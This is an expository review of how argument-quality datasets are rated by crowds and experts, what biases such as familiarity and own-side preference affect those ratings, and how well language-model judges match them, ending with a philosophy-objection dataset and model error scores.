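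Both teams also gave less weight to workers who often disagreed with others. This is a sensible way to deal with people who click at random, but a worker who regularly noticed a flaw everyone else missed would also lose influence, which pushes the final scores toward the majority's taste.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Asking raters to compare two arguments, instead of scoring each one separately, avoids the problem that one rater's 2 may be another's 3. Researchers can turn the comparisons into a score for each argument with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an argument's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two arguments' strengths.

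Take three arguments against the death penalty: the state may execute an innocent person, everyone has a right to life, and juries may acquit guilty defendants. Suppose 15 people compare the first two and 10 choose the innocence argument. Another 15 compare the right to life with the jury argument, and 10 choose the right to life. Both results are two to one, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit them exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Nobody has compared the innocence argument with the jury argument, but the model predicts the innocence argument would win 4/(4+1), or 80%, of the time.

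With real data there is rarely an exact fit. A program instead looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising

$$\sum \log\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j},$$

where each term is a comparison that argument $i$ won against argument $j$. An argument that won every comparison would get an infinite strength, so Gienapp and colleagues add an imaginary opponent against which every argument has one win and one loss. They also extend the formula to allow for ties.

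Because the model can fill in missing comparisons, researchers don't need to collect them all. Gienapp and colleagues tested this on 20 of Habernal and Gurevych's topics, using one worker's choice for each of a sample of pairs. With 14% of the original judgments, the rankings correlated 0.92 on average with those from all the data. With 7%, the correlation was 0.82. For a given number of judgments, covering more pairs worked better than asking several workers about the same pair. But with only one worker per pair, nobody can check directly whether a second worker would have agreed.

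The model also assumes that a single scale can explain all the choices. Suppose 15 people compare the innocence argument with the jury argument, and 8 choose the jury argument, perhaps because it is new to them. The best-fitting strengths become roughly 1.4 for innocence, 1.2 for the right to life and 1 for the jury argument. The innocence argument still ranks first even though it lost that comparison, but its predicted share of wins against the right to life falls from 67% to 54%. If raters value evidence in one comparison and novelty in another, the scores mix the two.

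Habernal and Gurevych removed such contradictions. After setting ties aside, they discarded the pairs that would have made the ranking circular, which left 11,650 of about 12,800. Many of the discarded pairs probably reflected careless answers, but removing them made the published data more consistent than the workers' opinions were. They then ranked the arguments with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, instead of Bradley–Terry.

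In either case, the scores summarise what the raters chose, not why. The jury argument in the first example has the lowest strength, and it would have the same strength if the raters had made the same choices by picking the arguments they had heard before.

### Votes and changed minds

Other collections use people's judgments from real debates. Users of the website Kialo vote on how much impact a claim has, and Gretz and colleagues describe a dataset of more than 47,000 such claims on 471 topics. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and give credit to replies that changed it. In Oxford-style debates, the audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support wins.

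With these records, nobody has to guess what would persuade a friend or most people. But persuasion depends on much besides the argument. In the studies that Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed, replies on Change My View were more likely to persuade when the writer exchanged replies with the person whose view they hoped to change, and when many people took part in the discussion. A study of similar forum data found that the author's reputation mattered too. A reputation may be a reason to trust someone's facts, but it doesn't make the stated reasons support the conclusion any better.

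The three sources also differ in who judges and what they judge. On Change My View, the judge is the person who held the opposing view, so a reply gets no credit merely for agreeing with its reader. Kialo users can vote for claims they already believed, so consensus can affect the ratings more easily. Audiences vote after a debate on the whole performance, so it is hard to attribute a change in votes to any one argument.

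### Whether raters prefer familiar text

If raters prefer familiar text, their ratings will favour it however carefully researchers combine them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, called this preference *typicality bias* and tested for it in HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt whose correctness ratings were equal. They then used two base models, which had gone through pretraining but not the later stages, to calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer, written here as $\ell$. Finally, they fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which this number determines an answer's strength:

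$$\log\frac{P(\text{first rated more helpful})}{P(\text{second rated more helpful})}=\alpha\,(\ell_1-\ell_2).$$

If predictability made no difference, α (unrelated to Krippendorff's α) would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Since $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of perplexity, an α of 0.57 means that an answer with half its rival's perplexity has about 1.5 times the odds of winning it would have if the two were equally predictable. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave smaller values, 0.46 and 0.49.

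Zhang and colleagues also looked at two other collections of human choices, without matching for correctness. People preferred the more predictable answer in 52% to 61% of pairs, depending on the base model and the collection.

The effect is clear, but its cause is uncertain because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and any of these could make an answer both more predictable and more helpful. The regression on matched pairs included no other predictors, so it can't separate these qualities from familiarity. Equal correctness ratings are also a noisy control, since raters may give the same mark to answers that differ in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological findings that people like what they have encountered before and tend to judge easily processed text truer and better. These explanations are plausible, but the regression doesn't test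 them. It also concerns the wording of chatbot answers, so it gives no direct evidence that people prefer common arguments when the wording is equally predictable.

If raters are biased toward conventional answers, collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model could estimate people's preferences perfectly and still preserve their taste for conventional answers. The paper also disputes that models trained on such data must produce too little variety, since some produce too much. A reward model can give higher scores to conventional text in either case.

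### Whether raters favour their own side

Raters also give higher ratings to arguments for conclusions they already accept. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments that Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann published in *Cognition*. Participants said how much they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated an argument about each. In the first experiment, agreement with the conclusion affected the ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Asking about beliefs after the arguments instead of before made no apparent difference.

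The most convincing check was in the third experiment, where the researchers used essentially the same contradictory sentences to argue for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning conclusion on each topic. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that supported their own side. Because the sentences were nearly identical, the difference must have come mainly from the conclusion.

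Two related experiments measured how much belief in a conclusion affects ratings of arguments for it. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, had 152 Americans rate arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than internally inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Ratings rose by 1.95 points between complete disbelief and complete belief in the conclusion. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments...*, found effects of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality among 112 people. They had told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is close to the definition of merit, so careful instructions evidently don't remove the effect of belief.

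These comparisons don't show that belief always matters more than quality. They contrast the most extreme believers with the most extreme disbelievers, but the bad arguments were only moderately bad, and worse ones would have widened the gap in quality. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues acknowledge that using prior beliefs isn't always a mistake. Someone with good independent evidence for a premise should find an argument that relies on it more convincing.

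In both experiments, belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so most of the effect should cancel out when a worker compares two arguments for the same conclusion, as in Habernal and Gurevych's data. It doesn't cancel out when raters score arguments one at a time, as IBM's workers and the Dagstuhl experts did. In the experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, each additional step of belief on a seven-point scale raised ratings of arguments for a claim by 0.30 and lowered ratings of arguments against it by 0.35. If one group of raters believes a claim one step more strongly, on average, than another, the gap between its ratings of the two sides will shift by 0.65 points, nearly as much as the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. Scores from such a group partly measure consensus, and a judge model can match them by giving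 higher marks to popular conclusions.

### Why a new argument may persuade more

Common arguments may be at a disadvantage when ratings measure whether an argument changes minds. In the 1970s, the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tried to explain why group discussion often moves members further in the direction they already leaned. According to their *persuasive arguments theory*, each member knows only some of the arguments on the issue and changes position on hearing others that seem both valid and new. An argument that everyone already knows has little further effect, even if it is excellent, because their opinions already take it into account.

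Research on repetition seems to conflict with this. People tend to judge a statement more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The experiments typically use isolated factual statements, so it is less clear how far the effect extends to arguments, where readers can also check whether the conclusion follows.

The two findings are compatible because rating an argument is different from being persuaded by it. A supporter of the death penalty who has heard about wrongful convictions for thirty years may call it a strong argument and remain a supporter. The same person might give the jury argument a lower rating but be more troubled by it. Prevalence could therefore raise an argument's score in the IBM collection while making it less likely to earn credit on Change My View, where people who post an opinion have probably met the standard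 objections. Bar-Haim and colleagues provide weak support for the first effect. Using arguments and scores from the IBM collection, they found that arguments matching a common point had higher quality scores.

Neither novelty nor familiarity guarantees that an argument is good. A bad argument can persuade people because it is new and they haven't yet heard the rebuttal.

### Which ratings could serve as a yardstick for merit

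The Dagstuhl scores for cogency and its parts are the best match for merit because they come from experts who were asked the right question. But they cover only about 300 usable arguments, and the three raters often disagreed, so the scores are good enough to identify a judge model that is badly wrong but not to rank good models that differ slightly. The logical scores in the Webis corpus are a reasonable second choice. They cover four times as many arguments and come from comparisons, which laypeople find easier to make, though workers who can't separate logic from general appeal will have the same halo problem as the experts.

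Researchers can use Habernal and Gurevych's pairs, but with more caution. Comparing arguments for the same side removes most own-side bias, but not the preference for familiar points, and an argument with a false premise may have won. The IBM scores mainly measure how well a general audience would receive an argument, so a judge model that matches them has learned something about popular appeal. Researchers should compare those scores only within one side of a topic. Forum credits and debate votes measure how persuasive an argument was to particular people, and researchers shouldn't use them to measure merit at all.

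Habernal and Gurevych let workers state their own standpoint on each topic, but none of these collections seems to record whether a rater had heard the argument before. Researchers could learn more about familiarity by asking raters this in future collections.

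## How closely model judgments match crowd and audience ratings

The best judge models agree with people about arguments roughly as well as people agree with each other, and one model already did in 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence that the models judge merit than it sounds, because people agree with each other so little and because a model that scored arguments only by how common they are could also reach moderate agreement.

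### Expert scores and debate votes in 2024

Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2, both long superseded, score the Dagstuhl arguments on the same 15 dimensions as the three experts. The researchers also recruited 108 students with no background in the study of argumentation and gave them simplified definitions of the dimensions. They gave each model the experts' definitions in some prompts and the students' in others, and sometimes asked it to explain its score.

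The models were far more consistent than the people. Krippendorff's α was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students, but between 0.73 and 0.99 among repeated runs of one model with one prompt. This consistency doesn't make the models accurate, since a judge that looked up how often each argument occurs would also give the same answer every time.

To compare models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used only the arguments to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. For the experts' cogency scores, that left 122 of 304 arguments. PaLM 2 did best on whether the language was appropriate and whether the argument helped to settle the issue, with α reaching 0.71 on both. GPT-3.5 did worst on sufficiency, where it disagreed with the experts systematically, which is worrying because sufficient support is central to merit. But some of the disagreement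 may only reflect leniency. The experts gave most texts the lowest mark for sufficiency, while GPT-3.5 tended towards the middle mark when it had the experts' definitions. Such a difference lowers α even if both raters rank the arguments identically.

A judge that ignored merit might also have done reasonably well here, because arguments that three strict experts score identically are probably clear cases, which a crude cue can often tell apart. The study didn't control for length, wording or stance, and Wachsmuth and Werner had warned of a length bias in this corpus.

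Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using models as extra raters, because adding five PaLM 2 runs to the experts' scores raised agreement (α) from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding a single run lowered it to 0.37. The increase with five runs came largely from the runs agreeing with one another, and five runs of a model that only measured how common an argument is could raise α in the same way.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used audience votes instead. The votes came from debate.org, a now-closed website where users debated in writing and other users voted on who had made the more convincing arguments. The researchers asked four models whether the side in favour, the side against, or neither had won each of 833 political debates, which had 4,871 votes in total. GPT-4 matched the majority in 60.5% of debates, GPT-3.5 in 42.7%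 and Mistral 7B in 37.7%. Llama 2, at 24.9%, did worse than the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

A single voter matched the majority 60.7% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as good as one voter. It may have been better, because the paper describes the voters' figure in two ways, and in one of them, each voter's own vote counts towards the majority. With about six votes per debate, that would noticeably inflate their figure.

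Length probably explains little of GPT-4's result, because Rescala and colleagues excluded debates in which one side wrote over 25% more than the other. They didn't control for wording or stance. If debate.org users tended to vote for the side they already agreed with, a model could predict the votes well from which side was popular there. Researchers could check this with the same data, because voters also recorded which side they agreed with before the debate. If GPT-4 could still predict the choices of voters who started out undecided, popularity would be a less likely explanation.

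Two further tasks used 121 debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. Models were given a voter's traits, such as party and religion, and predicted which side the voter agreed with before reading the debate and which side afterwards. GPT-4 was right 42.8% of the time about voters' earlier views and 44.4% of the time about their later views, when it could also read the debate. Crowd workers scored 39.3% and 39.9%. A conventional classifier trained on voters' traits did much better at predicting the earlier views, with an accuracy of 55% or 58% (the paper gives both). Success at these tasks depends on knowing what different kinds of people believe, so it would reveal little about how well a model judges an argument's quality.

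### Long debate speeches

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches, each about 600 words long. Human debaters gave 152 of them. The rest came from Project Debater, IBM's automatic debating system, and from simpler systems that IBM had compared it with. Some of these simpler systems joined together arguments by crowd workers, and others used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The models received nearly the same instructions.

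The researchers first compared the models with individual raters. They took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and measured agreement again using weighted κ. Several models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more closely.

They then compared each model's scores with the average of all 15 ratings, using Kendall's tau. It is based on the number of pairs of speeches that the two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, and it equals 1 when the orders match perfectly. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.66, with GPT-4o at 0.65 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.64. OpenAI's o3 reached only 0.53, so a reasoning model didn't necessarily agree better with people. Asking for a short justification before the score slightly improved agreement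 for most of the larger models.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher κ than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. This is because κ is higher when a model uses the five-point scale as people do, while tau depends only on the order of the ratings.

Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did, but they scored them more harshly, especially the machine-generated ones. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as the human raters did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive, and that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out extreme scores. Averaging can't explain this gap, however, because it brings the scores of individual speeches closer together without changing the mean for GPT-2's speeches as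 a group.

The human raters may have been too lenient. One GPT-2 speech in favour of raising fuel tax includes the claim that a tax on fuel will reduce the cost of fuel. The speech also includes a very familiar reason for such a tax, climate change, so a judge that only looked for common points would have little reason to mark it down. The low scores that strong models gave GPT-2 are therefore some evidence that they respond to more than how common an argument is, although telling sense from nonsense is an easy test of merit.

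That easy distinction may also account for much of the 0.66. The figure pools speeches from every source and across 76 topics, and Sternlicht and colleagues don't report a separate one for the 152 human speeches, which differ less obviously in quality. All the speeches support their motion, so stance is constant within a topic, but a judge could still raise the figure by giving higher scores to speeches for popular motions. The speeches are similar in length, which leaves less room for length bias. Wording is a bigger worry because the study didn't control for it.

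In a further experiment, five of the best judges all rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human debaters. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, with repetitions and false starts, whereas GPT-4.1's read like edited essays. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may have raised GPT-4.1's scores, and they had no human ratings of the new speeches for comparison.

### Twelve open-weight models on short arguments

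Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 models on the Webis corpus in May 2026. The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Olmo 2 and Command-R families and had 7 billion to 104 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Anyone can download them, which makes the study easy to repeat, but none was a frontier model by 2026.

Each model compared 13,952 pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, answering A, B or tie. It did this with three different prompts, which gave it a bare question, three examples of human choices on the same topic, or a list of finer criteria to think through. The researchers ran each prompt three times, took the majority answer, and computed Bradley–Terry scores from the results. Llama-3.3-70B did best with the examples, but only slightly worse without them. All figures in the table are averages over the three dimensions.

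| Judge | Same choice as the crowd worker | Published κ | Linear correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.8% | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Always "A" | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-22B, bare question | 42.9% | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The best κ, 0.493, would normally count as moderate agreement. But a judge that always answers "A" gets 0.43 here, and by the usual definition of Cohen's κ it should get exactly zero, because all its matches are due to chance. The published values therefore can't be on the usual scale. People chose A in about 47% of pairs, B in about 40%, and a tie in the rest. If Llama used the three answers in the same proportions, chance alone would produce about 40% agreement, and the usual formula would give

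$$\kappa=\frac{0.529-0.397}{1-0.397}\approx 0.22.$$

The correlations are better evidence that the model tracks something in the human scores, since both baselines have correlations near zero. Llama's linear correlation was 0.473, and its rank correlations were 0.477 (Spearman) and 0.327 (Kendall, which is usually lower on the same data). These are moderate at best, and prevalence alone could produce similar values, since the invented blind judge described earlier reached 0.45.

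Ocampo and colleagues report no controls that would rule this out. The two arguments in a pair shared a topic but could differ in length and style, and the researchers don't mention restricting pairs to one side of the debate. It is also unclear how much better a perfect judge could do, because only one crowd worker judged each pair.

None of the three dimensions was easier to judge than the others. For the best model, the linear correlation was 0.474 for logical quality, 0.476 for rhetorical and 0.469 for dialectical. The three may be equally hard to judge, but a halo effect in both the workers' and the model's answers would also produce this pattern. The prompts didn't tell the models to ignore the other two dimensions when rating one, and Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might rate an argument's logic by how confidently it is phrased.

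Their summary describes the answers as stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases. That figure comes from the least stable configuration, Mistral-22B with examples, and counts only the pairs that got three different answers in three runs. All three runs of that configuration agreed on just 35% of pairs. Of the 36 configurations, 26 gave the same answer all three times on at least 90% of pairs. Many configurations, including the best one, never changed an answer. This is surprising at a setting meant to allow some randomness, and it may mean that the runs weren't fully independent.

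### Why a model can match the majority more often than people match each other

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's judgments with those of 288 people, who each chose the argument they preferred in ten pairs drawn from a pool of 50. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time. GPT-5-mini, the judge model, matched the human majority in 72.0% of pairs, which at first seems to favour the model heavily.

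The 56% agreement between people and the model's 72.0% measure different things. Suppose that people split two to one on every pair of arguments. Two people chosen at random both pick the more popular argument with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both pick the other with probability 1/9, so they agree 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, as the study found. But each of them matches the majority 67% of the time. The average majority in the study was 65.2%, so the model's 72.0% should be compared with about 65% rather than 56%.

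The same assumption lets us compare the model with individuals. If it picks the popular argument 72% of the time, it agrees with a randomly chosen person

$$0.72\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.28\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 57\%$$

of the time, which is barely more than the 56% for two people. The estimate is slightly low if the model does better on pairs where the majority is larger. That happens with chat answers, according to *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), in which judge models matched the human winner more often when the five human raters agreed more. With only 50 pairs, the 72% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

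A judge can match the majority more often than the typical person does because each person's choice reflects personal tastes and lapses of attention. Many of these cancel out in a vote, but a preference that most people share remains. If two thirds of people picked whichever argument made the more familiar point, a judge that always did the same would match the majority every time. Agreement with a majority is therefore a particularly poor way to tell merit from prevalence.

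Consensus is not a plausible explanation in this study, because every argument supported the same conclusion, a ban on single-use plastics. Prevalence could still be one, because the arguments covered different subtopics, such as ocean pollution and the success of existing bans, and people and the model may both have preferred the better-known ones. Wording could also have helped the model, since the researchers deliberately varied how the arguments were built. Elsewhere in the paper, Bamberger and colleagues compared arguments whose lengths differed by no more than five characters, but they don't mention such matching in their main account of the human check.

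### Models agree with each other more than with people

In Ocampo and colleagues' study, scores from Llama-3.3-70B, which was given examples, and Qwen2.5-72B, which was given only the question, each had a correlation of about 0.47 with the human scores. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with each other.

Noise in the human scores could explain this only if there were a lot of it. If both models measured what the crowd scores measure and differed from them only through random error, the reliability of the crowd scores would have to be 0.47² / 0.83 ≈ 0.27. The estimate for IBM's ten-worker scores was 0.59. A reliability of 0.27 is possible with one worker per pair, though nobody has measured it.

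Otherwise, the two models share something that the crowd lacks. It could be a better grasp of merit, since the crowd is not a very demanding standard. It could also be a shared bias, because developers train both models on much of the same web text. If the models had learned which points are common in that text, they would agree closely without assessing either argument.

Models also seem to make similar errors when they rate debate speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues combined the scores of 15 strong model judges and got a tau of 0.66 with the human average, no better than GPT-4.1 alone. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, combining the scores should have cancelled some of the errors and improved the result. Combining scores did help with three weak judges, which reached 0.45 together, compared with 0.40 for the best of them alone.

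Nobody seems to have published results for current frontier models on the Dagstuhl, Webis or debate-speech collections. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) does cover newer models, but on legal arguments. Models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o wrote arguments, and judge models decided how persuasive they were. Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and agreed on only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o's the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked them last. Stance can't explain that difference, because the graduates only compared arguments for the same side. The judge models were apparently responding to something that mattered less to the graduates, but the comparison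 doesn't show whether it was better reasoning, more familiar points or smoother wording.

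## Judging philosophical arguments rated by experts

Crowd ratings mix merit with popular appeal, and the expert scores in the Dagstuhl corpus cover only about 300 usable texts. A newer collection of rated objections to arguments in philosophy, politics and AI safety comes closer to measuring merit. Most of the ratings come from researchers who work on such questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) announced a larger one, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

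| | Paper, September 2025 | Release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Objections | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

Each entry pairs a *position*, a text that states or defends a view, with an objection to it. Most positions in the 2025 version came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and some from students' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 objections.

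### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Utilitarianism is the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can tell good objections to it from bad ones, even though nobody can look up whether it is correct. Suppose Alice defends the theory. Bob could reply that it conflicts with our intuitions about cases such as killing one person to save five, or that it has problems if the amount of well-being is infinite. Both replies are reasonable if Alice hasn't dealt with them. If she has said she is only discussing finite cases, the reply about infinity is almost irrelevant. The reply about intuitions attacks something more central to the theory, but the one about infinity is harder to dispute. Utilitarians and their opponents could agree on these judgments.

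Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. They also note that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence supports the thesis only up to a point, since an argument can get into a textbook by being famous, and people may call it important because everyone discusses it. A better test is whether raters who disagree about a conclusion can agree on how good an argument is.

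### What the raters score

The raters give each objection seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the claims under attack are false |
| Strength | The objection completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the objection is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what the objection means |
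| Dead weight | Nothing in the text contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The objection makes one point, not several independent ones |
| Overall | The objection refutes the position and is otherwise well made |

Strength multiplied by centrality estimates how much of the position the objection refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. An objection that proves X false lowers that chance by a third, to 50%. Its centrality is therefore about 1/3 and its strength is 1, so it refutes about a third of the position. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. A perfect refutation in a muddled and mistaken text might get only 0.5.

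This is close to the definition of merit, and some of the rules explicitly keep popularity out of the scores. If a position argues that the mind is not physical, the objection that most philosophers disagree gets a strength of zero because it appeals to authority. Raters also must not lower an objection's score because they have heard it before. They have to imagine reading the position without having thought of any objections.

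Another rule counts against some common objections. If everyone who holds a position would already know a point and could accept it without changing their mind, the point is "priced in" and earns little credit. One position in the dataset is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation has presumably thought of that, but may not have taken it seriously enough. Four raters gave this objection overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and discussion didn't resolve their disagreement. The rule may slightly lower the experts' scores for common objections, whereas IBM's question about what to recommend for a speech probably favoured common arguments.

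### Agreement before and after discussion

Rating a short position and objection takes 5 to 15 minutes. Raters don't see where the objection came from, and at first they don't see each other's scores. When their scores differ widely, they discuss why and may add a revised rating, but the dataset keeps the original.

Four people rated the same 52 objections to 19 positions, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others had scored it differently. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences on all the dimensions, with the overall score counting for half. The raters' scores were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average before the discussion, and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5, the best model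 at the time, was 0.169 away. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because their own final scores make up the average.

Nearly all the large disagreements shrank until the ratings were within 0.3 of each other. In one case, raters agreed closely on the strength of an objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Lay raters in the experiments by Deans-Browne and colleagues rarely separated an argument's strength from their own view of its conclusion. But this is only one case, and the four people who rated everything wrote the paper together, so they may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject.

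The separation also fails for some objections. One position holds that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. An objection to it compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Raters gave this objection overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Such an objection works only if the reader shares the intuition, and people's intuitions often match the conclusions they already hold. According to Cooper and colleagues, misreadings and differing interpretations caused more of the disagreement than intuitions did.

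Comparing individuals avoids the problem with the average. On the 209 objections that both Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper rated, Oesterheld's scores were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away. The two other raters who shared more than 100 objections with Cooper were also closer to her than GPT-5 was. With crowd ratings, the best models had already matched an individual rater. The experts evidently agreed on something that GPT-5's scores did not reflect.

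### An error measure based on pairs

Cooper and colleagues rank models by their *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which compares objections to the same position two at a time. If the model puts two objections in the same order as the expert, the loss for that pair is zero. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the expert's overall scores, and if it scores them equally, the loss is half that difference. The measure averages these losses over all pairs for a position, then over all positions.

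Suppose an expert gives three objections 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model has reversed the top two, which the expert scored 0.5 apart, and has the other two pairs in the right order. Its error is

$$\frac{0.5+0+0}{3}\approx 0.17.$$

If the judge had reversed only the bottom two objections instead, the error would be smaller, at 0.3/3 = 0.10, because the expert rated those two closer together. A judge that guessed at random would add half of each difference to its error on average, giving 0.27 for these three objections. Over the full 2025 dataset, random guessing had an error of 0.173.

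A model's leniency doesn't affect the measure, since adding 0.1 to all the model's scores leaves the result unchanged. The measure also holds consensus nearly constant. All the objections to a position target the same text, so a model gains nothing by scoring objections to unpopular views higher. But prevalence can still vary, because one objection to a position may be much better known than another.

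### The is/ought case

Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that statements about what *is* the case can ever imply what someone *ought* to do. One position in the dataset is that they can, based on an example with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both premises appear purely factual, but together they imply that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

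Three experts gave overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 to the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it.

In a corrected version of the objection, the "ought" is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same experts rated this version 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

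Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, gave the bad objection 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness. In its explanation, it wrote that the first premise only describes a belief, and the objection fails for that reason. It then wrote that the premise contains hidden moral content anyway, and called this "a well-known fallacy" in attempts to get from "is" to "ought".

Opus 4 seems to have given the objection credit because it is familiar, without properly checking whether it applied to this premise. Hiding an "ought" in the premises is a well-known mistake, and pointing it out is often the right reply to an argument of this kind.

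But the case doesn't prove that familiarity caused the score. Cooper and colleagues chose it because it was one of Opus 4's largest errors, and they don't report how the model scored the corrected version. If it gave that version 0.95, it ranked the two correctly and only scored the bad one too high. Opus 4 may also have confused mentioning a moral claim with making one, a mistake it could also have made about a new objection. The researchers attribute the error to the model reaching its conclusion without thinking very much. They found that prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some errors of this kind. The phrase "well-known fallacy" isn't good evidence of what produced the score either, because a model's written explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

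A variant of the case would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the position claimed to derive a fact about the weather from two premises that aren't about the weather: Aunt Dahlia believes it is raining in Paris, and all her beliefs are true. The objection that the first premise already amounts to the claim that it is raining in Paris fails for the same reason as the moral objection, but it doesn't resemble any famous objection. A model that rejected this objection but accepted its moral counterpart would probably be responding to familiarity, while one that accepted both would more likely be confused about reported beliefs. A convincing test would need many such pairs, on many subjects.

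### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The 2025 paper ranked 42 models by how well they reproduced Emery Cooper's ratings. The results are now out of date, but they show how quickly models improved.

| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had tested on the Dagstuhl corpus, did barely better than chance. GPT-5's error was less than half that of random guessing, with a margin of error of 0.016.

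Newer and larger models generally ranked higher. Cooper and colleagues had worried that newer models might do worse, because developers train them to please users and to be cautious, which could make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas. Newer models could still do worse on objections that challenge popular views, since an average over hundreds of objections might not show this.

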